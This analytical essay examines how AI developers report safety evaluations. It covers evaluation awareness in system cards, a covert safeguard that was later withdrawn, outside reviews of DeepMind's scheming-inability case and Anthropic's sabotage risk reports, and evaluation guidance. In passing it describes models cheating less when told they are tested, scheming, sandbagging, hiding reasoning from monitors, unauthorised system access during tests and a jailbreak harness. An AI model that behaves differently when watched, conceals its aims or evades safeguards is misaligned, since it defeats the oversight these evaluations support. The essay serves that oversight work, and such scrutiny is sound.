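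*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this its main complaint about the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card reports evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 meant weak evidence, or awareness unconnected to anything the model did. Only scores of 6 or more counted towards the 43%, and these required a link between the awareness and a concrete choice.

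The 43% is therefore the share of transcripts in which awareness appeared to influence the model. The share in which the model noticed the test at all could be higher. cheema credits Anthropic with making a serious effort to measure awareness and admitting that awareness lowers confidence in the results. But the card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness improved or worsened the model's conduct, or by how much.

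If awareness always prevented misconduct in those 43% of transcripts, and the model would otherwise have misbehaved in them as often as in the rest, a measured misconduct rate of 1% would correspond to about 1.75% without awareness. That difference might not change any decision. But if awareness mainly occurs in the scenarios where the model would otherwise misbehave most often, the rate without awareness could be many times higher, and readers of the card cannot tell which case applies.

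Evaluators can study how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing its internal representations of being tested and comparing the results with and without suppression. The June card for Mythos 5 has a section on this suppression. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much simpler comparison. In one environment where Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat, some prompts began by stating that the model was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the line and 53% with it.

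The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, chosen because it seemed the most revealing, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Being told about a test also differs from working out that one is happening. Still, the experiment directly measures the effect that cheema found missing from the card.

### Differences between the tested and released systems

Evaluators often test dangerous capabilities on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse. This is good practice because a refusal can hide an ability, but it requires evidence that the tested version is as capable as the released one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, discloses in a footnote that the company did not directly compare the two versions but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

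In September, the disclosure of which model version was tested became contradictory. Anthropic begins the summary of findings in the Mythos 5.1 card by saying that all the evaluations in the section used the final model. Two pages later, it says that several biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, which the expert testers also generally used. The later passage is more specific and probably correct. A reader who stopped at the summary would misunderstand which version the experts generally tested.

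Safeguards can create a larger difference after release. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card described a new restriction on requests for help with developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original paragraph. Unlike other safeguards, which openly passed requests to a weaker model, this one would be invisible to users. It would limit the model's effectiveness, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

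The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor objected that undisclosed safeguards confound outside evaluation. A low score on an AI research task could mean that Fable 5 lacked the ability or that the safeguard was working, and evaluators couldn't tell which from the answer. The small share of traffic affected does little to reduce this problem, because an organisation that tests AI research ability is likely to be among the few whose requests trigger the safeguard.

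Public descriptions of the model did not reflect this restriction well. The card's executive summary mentions safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and describes Fable 5's scores as broadly comparable to Mythos 5's where its safety classifiers do not trigger. The launch text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, went further, stating that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to another model and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Sessions with deliberately weakened answers also involved no fallback, so the performance claim was wrong for the users in them, who had no way to notice.

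Anthropic reversed the policy within a day or so. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, *Fortune*). Requests of this kind now visibly fall back to an Opus model, and the card's change log records the new wording.

Critics also speculated about Anthropic's motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The documents show that users could not see the restriction operating, and that the card disclosed it but the executive summary did not mention it. These facts are consistent with commercial self-interest, sincere worry, or a summary written before someone added the disclosure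 to the card. Anthropic probably was not trying to keep the policy secret, since it printed it in the card, but if it had wanted users to know, it would have told them when the restriction applied.

### From a biology exercise to the news

One finding in the June card shows how qualifications disappear between the tests and the headlines. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could substitute for rare expertise by pairing six PhD biologists with six experts in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered version of rice blast, a fungal disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The card calls this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation, and suggests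 that access to the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

Six teams are too few to support much of a conclusion. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places in 20% of such contests, so the result is compatible with no difference, or with a moderate advantage for specialists and some luck. Because all six teams had the model, the exercise also does not show how far apart they would have been without it. In September Anthropic repeated the exercise with the newer Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones, and the specialists came out slightly ahead. Chance is a more likely explanation for this than a better model partly restoring the gap. The conclusion in the September card is also more careful: generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario".

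The time savings rest on estimates too. Expert graders judged that the June teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no one measured this. In September, seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. The November card, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, reports that most participants called a different set of tasks impossible within 16 hours. The time limit makes this a much weaker claim, since a task that nobody can finish in two days may be routine in a month.

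The June card's summary of findings omits the exercise but keeps its implications. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, though this is much less clear than for earlier models, and that it may now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also says that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model without safeguards, for example by stealing it, but it did not think such states were prioritising this. It rates the overall risk as low but significantly uncertain, and higher than for any previous model.

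The executive summary includes the verdict, the admission that it is less clear than before, and a warning that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The summary is fair for its length of about 60 words, but it leaves out the chance of theft, the replacement of experts in some areas, and the company's view that the overall remaining risk was higher than for any of its earlier models.

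Outside the card, attention moved from the verdict to the safeguards. On the day of release, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told *Fortune* that the company had the right guardrails to make the model accessible "generally in a safe manner". Goldman summarised the company's position as confidence that the new guardrails were enough to ensure that dangerous skills, mainly finding software vulnerabilities, did not fall into the wrong hands. The card's executive summary was more cautious, describing the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Goldman's summary left out that qualification, but because it paraphrases the company, it doesn't show whether Anthropic or the reporter removed it.

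Five months later, Anthropic's own announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covered the same point briefly. Its opening paragraph describes the safeguards as "strong" and gives them as the reason the company can offer Fable to all users. Journalists and customers are most likely to repeat the opening paragraph, though a list of caveats would be out of place there.

The executive summary also simplifies outside evaluators' findings. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities. METR considered the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, and thought the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects. The executive summary reports only that METR's testing was "consistent" with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below Anthropic's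 human engineers. This is accurate, but METR's results were also consistent with the model being more capable than the tasks could measure.

The September wording is more misleading. The executive summary states that "external testing" by METR produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own. METR (2026) says it based its assessment primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days, to complement this. Two assessments that share much of their evidence will tend to agree, so their agreement is weaker support than "external testing" implies. METR's fuller account is in the body of the same card.

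METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic therefore had an opportunity to soften the wording, but the disclosure doesn't show whether it did. Publishing the first draft beside the final version would let readers see what changed.

### Underclaiming

Samuel Bowman described the opposite error in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). Language researchers who disliked hype habitually stressed what AI systems could not do, often citing failures that newer systems had overcome. For example, a 2017 experiment misled reading-comprehension systems by adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage, and later papers cited the result as if it applied to the best systems of their own time. Bowman argued that such claims damage the credibility researchers need to warn about real harms, and leave people less prepared for more capable systems.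 Citing Hong and colleagues' biology trial now as evidence that current AI cannot help novices is the same mistake, because the trial used models from mid-2025.

Understating a model's ability in a safety report can make the model look safer than it is. The September card bases its CB-2 verdict partly on poor calibration and on mistakes that only experts would catch, flaws that expert testers observed in the helpful-only version. Anthropic says it also saw some of these flaws in Mythos 5.1 itself, but notes that they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the released model is more capable than the tests suggest, and part of the argument for its safety depends on faults it does not fully share. Evaluators could check this by repeating a few harmless tasks that neither version would refuse on the released model and comparing error rates.

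The same card exaggerates the danger at the lower threshold, CB-1. After the test results, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1. The summary of findings explains that this is difficult to say with full confidence, and that Anthropic has conservatively treated earlier models as having crossed the threshold. But in the executive summary, the company judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", and could therefore meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. This presents a precaution as a finding, and a legislator who read only the executive summary would believe that Anthropic had established something its own testers left open. The June card said "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities", which is accurate and only slightly longer.

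## What outside reviewers found in AI safety cases

People found most of the discrepancies in the previous section by comparing two passages of a published document. A safety case should make such checks easier because it has to spell out the steps between the evidence and the conclusion. Outside reviewers have worked through one safety case from Google DeepMind and several from Anthropic.

### Recording doubt in a safety case

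A safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence, along with the context in which the claims hold and the assumptions behind them. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any of these parts, such as evidence that a claim is false, a fault in a test, or a gap between what the test measured and what the claim is about.

In 2021 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the safety of computer systems, set out Assurance 2.0, a strict method for building safety cases. Authors search for defeaters, or doubts that could undermine the case, as they build it, and record each one with its answer. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Authors cannot remove every doubt, and those that remain are called residual doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* states that in a safety-critical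 case, someone must assess, communicate and accept the risk from each residual doubt.

The table shows how a developer might do this for the invented test of 520 harmful requests.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 100 requests of this kind |
| Context | One model version, without outside safeguards, asked once per request |
| Evidence | An automated judge labelled all 520 answers harmless |
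| Defeater | The judge may have missed some harmful answers |
| Answer | Two experts read all 520 answers without seeing the labels and found none harmful |
| Residual doubt | 30 of the requests concern chemistry, and neither expert is a chemist |
| Reason for accepting it | A separate filter in the released product blocks harmful chemistry requests |

The experts' reading resolves the defeater for 490 requests. But if they misjudged all 30 chemistry answers, the model failed on almost 6% of the sample. The matching non-claim would be "This test does not show how often the model gives harmful answers about chemistry." A non-claim only warns the reader, while stating a residual doubt also commits the developer to a reason for going ahead. A reviewer can attack that reason, in this case by testing the filter.

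People can fill in such a table without thinking about the danger. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet not long before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government, and his Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". It did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence, so the people who accepted the case did not know how many hazards were unresolved.

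### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's 2025 case concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way, whatever its aims. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of itself and its circumstances.
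2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind based the first premise on published literature and its own threat analysis, and the second on five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests.

Six people reviewed the case, each for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield helped design the review. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid groupthink.

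The reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear claim about what the model cannot do, which avoids the harder task of proving that its aims are good. They also praised it for presenting the argument clearly, designing thoughtful tests and releasing them for others to use. They considered the case unusually open about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of the ways its argument could fail, compared with most public justifications for releasing a model.

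The reviewers first struggled to work out what the case covered, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described such harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which incidents those are. The reviewers said that until society agrees, the developer has to state the scale of harm it means. For their review, they took severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

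The reviewers also could not tell whether the system DeepMind described was the model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind applied the case to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. It was unclear whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

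The reviewers also questioned how long the safety case would stay valid. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough to assume that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so the reviewers pointed out that DeepMind is working to increase abilities that the case depends on the model lacking. They wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

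### Counter-examples and weak tests

DeepMind justified requiring such a high level of stealth by analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind labelled the support for this argument "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, with no worked example or case study.

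The reviewers offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth; in both cases, someone had privileged access and the ordinary checks failed.

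The Knight Capital loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike meets it. Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's premise concerns a model that has to hide its intentions. The CrowdStrike case still weakens that premise considerably. If ordinary checks can miss one disastrous mistake, they might also miss sabotage that looks like a mistake, and such sabotage may require much less stealth than the most skilled humans have. If so, a model could fail all five stealth tests and still be dangerous.

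The whole case would then rest on the situational awareness argument, which did not satisfy the reviewers either. DeepMind had cited two papers as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read these papers as supporting only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

The reviewers then graded the test results in words, choosing not to publish numbers because the necessary probabilities would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. For both abilities, they judged that the results moderately confirmed a narrow claim about how the model performed on these tests, and only weakly confirmed the broader claim that it lacked the ability in actual use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another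 than a reader might assume from their number.

More fundamentally, the reviewers objected that DeepMind had not justified the step from a model's behaviour on specific tasks to the claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, they argued that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for a decision with such high stakes. They also wanted evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, as regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. If this objection is right, every inability case based only on behavioural tests fails, however good the tests are. The support for it comes partly from Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier work, so it is less independent than the counter-examples.

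DeepMind had itself acknowledged that a model might get around human oversight and that experts disagree about how much situational awareness a schemer needs. It had also listed defeaters that it considered important, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took these defeaters to be residual doubts that DeepMind had accepted. Assurance 2.0 requires an estimate of the risk from each such doubt and a reason why that risk is acceptable, and the reviewers found neither.

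How serious these faults are depends on what the document was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. A research paper can omit a full hazard analysis and an account of the company's management, but it still needs to define its central term. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

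### Anthropic's pilot report and METR's first review

Anthropic's cases have had closer outside scrutiny. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and similar models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report considered nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe and made three general claims: the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

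METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accompanied Anthropic's report. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, the assessment of all nine routes and the first of the three general claims, and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It graded each objection as minor, significant or critical by its effect on the conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a claim without changing the conclusion, while a critical issue would probably have changed it. The final review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft had 17 minor and six significant issues, many of which Anthropic addressed before publication.

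METR's first significant objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a hidden aim without writing it down. Anthropic had argued that the model would need written reasoning to plan a deception, so monitors would probably see signs of it. METR replied that training could make such concealment almost automatic. METR also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness distorting its alignment tests. Its third objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of later models.

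METR also raised some minor issues. Anthropic had cited how easy it was to trick Opus 4 with malicious prompts as a sign of limited ability, but METR considered this almost irrelevant, since a capable model can be easy to trick. METR asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. The three researchers who graded biology reports with STREAM had made the same complaint that month.

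The review's most valuable result came from METR asking Anthropic to confirm a list of factual assumptions, including several about the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before an answer. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave things out, which makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

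### Limitations and scope in the August 2026 report

By August 2026 Anthropic had made its doubts easier to find. Anthropic lists four limitations after the eight claims in its chapter on misalignment:

- models might be better at covert action than the company believes
- relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow
- evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes
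- some misalignment might appear only in particular situations, and be harder to find and more harmful than expected

Three of the four limitations correspond to specific claims. The first is a defeater for Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The third threatens the alignment assessment that supports Claim 3, and the fourth threatens Claim 4, that expected harm from unknown misalignment of this kind is low. Readers can therefore see which part of the argument would fail if a doubt proved justified, which they couldn't learn from a general paragraph about immature science. The limitations also come before the overall rating, where they could still affect it.

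Questions outside the chapter's scope differ from limitations because the chapter does not address them. The 2025 pilot, for example, excluded politically biased content and help for novices making biological weapons, so its "very low" rating does not cover Opus 4's safety in those respects.

The list of limitations in the August argument does not mention that Claim 3 depends on how independent its supporting evidence is. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, rating such misalignment "unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it. This can be sound reasoning, because four independent pieces of evidence that each cut the odds by a factor of three would together cut them by a factor of 81. If all four largely repeat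 the same evidence, the combined factor is close to three. A model that hid its aims well could distort several of them at once, including the alignment assessment and the company's experience with earlier models.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well catch inconsistencies in a document that long, but its approval is weak evidence about whether models like it can be trusted.

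### From "very low" to "low"

According to The Next Web, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low" in its August report, up from "very low" in February. This was the report's most widely covered change.

Anthropic had been changing the wording of its risk rating for months. Its February report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and added that it would need to speed up its risk reduction work to keep risks low. The executive summary of the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 first gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the card. Seven weeks later, its August report on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2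 rated the risk "low".

The label "very low" had therefore stayed the same in April while the company's own estimate rose. A reader who followed only the label would not have noticed the increase until August, but a careful reader could tell from the phrase "higher than for previous models" that the risk was rising. The labels "low" and "very low" were also close in meaning. METR's 2025 review used both for the same risk, "low" in the summary and "very low" in the conclusions.

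Outside reviewers had identified some of the relevant uncertainty well before the change. METR raised two significant objections about hidden aims and evaluation awareness in October 2025, and Anthropic listed both subjects among its limitations in August 2026. The objections did not change the rating in 2025. METR wrote that its doubt about hidden aims had slightly reduced its confidence, but it still agreed with the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities. That was a good reason to accept the doubt in 2025, but it would weaken as models improved. An entry in the style of Assurance 2.0 would have recorded the reason beside the doubt and required the developer to reopen the question once a model became too capable for the reason to hold.

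The sequence of ratings does not establish whether the named doubts contributed to the August change. Anthropic wrote that the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low", which suggests a change in judgement as much as a new discovery. Model 2, which was not part of the June assessment, may have raised the rating. Security incidents are another possible influence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the company disclosed them on 30 July, and the August report covers the period only to 15 July.

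In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting such incidents, to strengthen its arguments about not finding any. The July disclosure followed a search of about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

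In all four cases, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The incidents may therefore be better evidence about the company's records than about the models' aims. When Anthropic published its February report on Opus 4.6, it did not know about an incident that had happened weeks earlier. If the report had included a non-claim giving the number and type of transcripts searched, readers could have judged how much weight to give "no incidents found".

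### Automated research and the unpublished doubt

METR has been more critical of Anthropic's case about automated research, where the danger is that AI speeds up the development of AI or other technology beyond what people can manage. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the rating could still be correct.

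METR (2026) published that review in two versions because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. It had done the same for its March review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and listed the differences between versions in an appendix (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore distinguish METR's opinion of Anthropic's original case from its opinion of the improved one, whereas from a final version alone they could not tell if the first draft had been weak.

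METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risks from automated research were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

Anthropic had expressed a similar doubt in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

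The public sentence may well be true, but it is clearly an overclaim, because it states as a finding what Anthropic privately regarded as its best guess, and it concerns a threshold meant to trigger a warning. Anthropic had already written the necessary non-claim. The public learned of it only because an outside reviewer had read both versions.

### What METR discloses about its own limits

Some of the best non-claims in the field are METR's statements about the limits of its own reviews. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) begins by stating that it is relatively lightweight and relies solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to its comments. *Anthropic Versus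 Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR gathered no separate evidence for the review, so that affirmation is mainly a judgement that Anthropic's account is plausible.

The extent of redaction has varied widely. In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions to be small and reasonable on balance, and named the only ones that mattered to its assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. By contrast, METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.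 Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than saying nothing, because readers learn which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they still cannot check them. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

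Reviewers' access has since increased. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over METR's published risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had started earlier and did not have this access. More access should produce better-informed reviews, but as long as companies can redact the evidence, reviewers will also know more that nobody else can verify.

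### How far to trust the reviews

Reviewers choose what to attack, and DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, in order to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe. A determined critic can find defeaters in almost any argument, so the number of objections is a poor measure of a case's quality. METR grades each objection by its effect on the conclusion, which is more informative, although the grades are also METR's judgement.

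Reviewers can also miss a failed assumption because it is outside the scope of their review. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's February reports dealt with sabotage and automated research. Neither covered the assumption that the filters against biological weapons were running, which was false for some contractors' traffic at the time, as mentioned earlier.

The hardest problem is that nobody learns whether a safety case was right. Suppose "very low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and "low" meant 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe would be 99.99% likely if the risk were very low and 99% likely if it were low, so it would be little help in telling which rating was correct. METR and Anthropic may agree because both judged well or because they made the same error, and nobody can tell which from the absence of a catastrophe.

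Researchers could also measure reviewers' skill by inserting several known faults into a published safety case, such as a test run on the wrong model version or a conclusion broader than its evidence, and counting how many a review team finds. They could give the same reviewers an unaltered case to see how many serious objections they raise when no faults have been inserted. Giving the same case to two teams would show how much the findings depend on the reviewers. The DeepMind review took four person-months, so such experiments would require a lot of work, but a developer could start with a single chapter.

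Until someone does this, the best evidence that outside review helps is that it turned up facts people could check without deciding whether the risk was low or very low. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained a model. While preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found an incident that its own search had missed. METR also had access to the private August report, where it found a doubt that the public version had left out.

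## Guidance, law and experience with compulsory statements

Unlike METR, most readers see only what a developer publishes, and official guidance and the law partly determine what that includes. Most current guidance calls for evaluators to describe the limits of their tests, but very little of it calls for them to name the conclusions that the tests therefore cannot support.

### What guidance asks evaluators to state

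*Declare and Justify* (2024), an early proposal and the most demanding, argues that regulators should require developers to declare the main assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. One such assumption is that a proxy test is valid. For example, a developer might conclude that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because it cannot troubleshoot laboratory protocols. That follows only if a model without that skill could not give anyone useful help. According to the paper, such an assumption might be justifiable for human misuse, provided evaluators understand the threat as well as an attacker would. But there is no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might succeed by a route no human would take. If a developer could not justify its assumptions, regulators would halt development, a much stricter remedy than a non-claim.

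Later guidance is voluntary and less demanding. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and intended mainly for technical staff. One of them is to report qualified claims. A qualified claim, such as "the model scored 90% on this benchmark with this harness", is narrower than a headline claim but still positive, so readers have to work out for themselves what it leaves open.

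Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes three additions to the draft. Two are non-claims that evaluators could use almost as they stand. One is that a single run does not establish that a model can do a task reliably, and the other is that higher accuracy does not imply greater reliability. The third addition would state whether a person will check the model's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough with a human in the loop and inadequate without one. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, trying each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily from one model to the next, but reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models are now old, but the two non-claims still hold because they concern what a reader may infer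 from a score.

NIST has since turned to uplift studies and opened a draft for comment in November, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten member governments include those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, develops shared methods for testing AI. Its *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026, puts the interpretation of results outside its scope, but still tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge any aspects they exclude and discuss the limits of construct validity. This advice covers only limitations, so an evaluator who wrote "we did not test requests in Arabic" would be following it even without adding that the result does not show how the model treats Arabic speakers.

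ISED, the Canadian department, comes closer to asking for a non-claim, since it asks evaluators to explain where their results may not generalise. It also asks them to disclose their relationship with the developer. It recommends a report template from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but warns that templates must stay flexible because overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming.

OpenAI comes closest to requiring non-claims. Its playbook divides the claims that evaluations support into three types:

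1. A system can do something when testers try hard to draw out its best performance.
2. One system does better than another under the same conditions.
3. A system's safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack.

OpenAI lists the evidence to report for each type of claim. For the first type, the evaluator should report the harness, tools and budget, and give a reason to think that the setup is a credible proxy for the claimed capability. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator should make clear that it is only a lower bound and not call it a capability ceiling. This amounts to a compulsory non-claim for one common case, because it explicitly rules out a conclusion that readers often draw.

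For the third type, testers should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could credibly mount. Otherwise, the result may support only a narrower claim about resistance to simpler prompting. By this standard, the invented test of 520 harmful requests supports only the narrower claim. UK AISI's experts mounted a stronger attack on GPT-5.5, using a coding agent to build a harness that carried one method of bypassing the safeguards from turn to turn. The harness produced forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The playbook does not settle how to evaluate misalignment, and OpenAI wants more research on how the harness affects those evaluations.

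In its own recommendations, published in November, Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input", and warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Taken literally, that definition limits every result to the inputs tested. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for researchers seeking grants, asks them to state what counts as a pass or a fail and to note gaps in the evidence, which is again a request for limitations.

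A non-claim also needs a definite claim to restrict. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that talk of "auditing" such claims is premature. If a system card describes a model only as "well aligned", adding a list of non-claims will not make clear what the developer is claiming.

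### What the law requires

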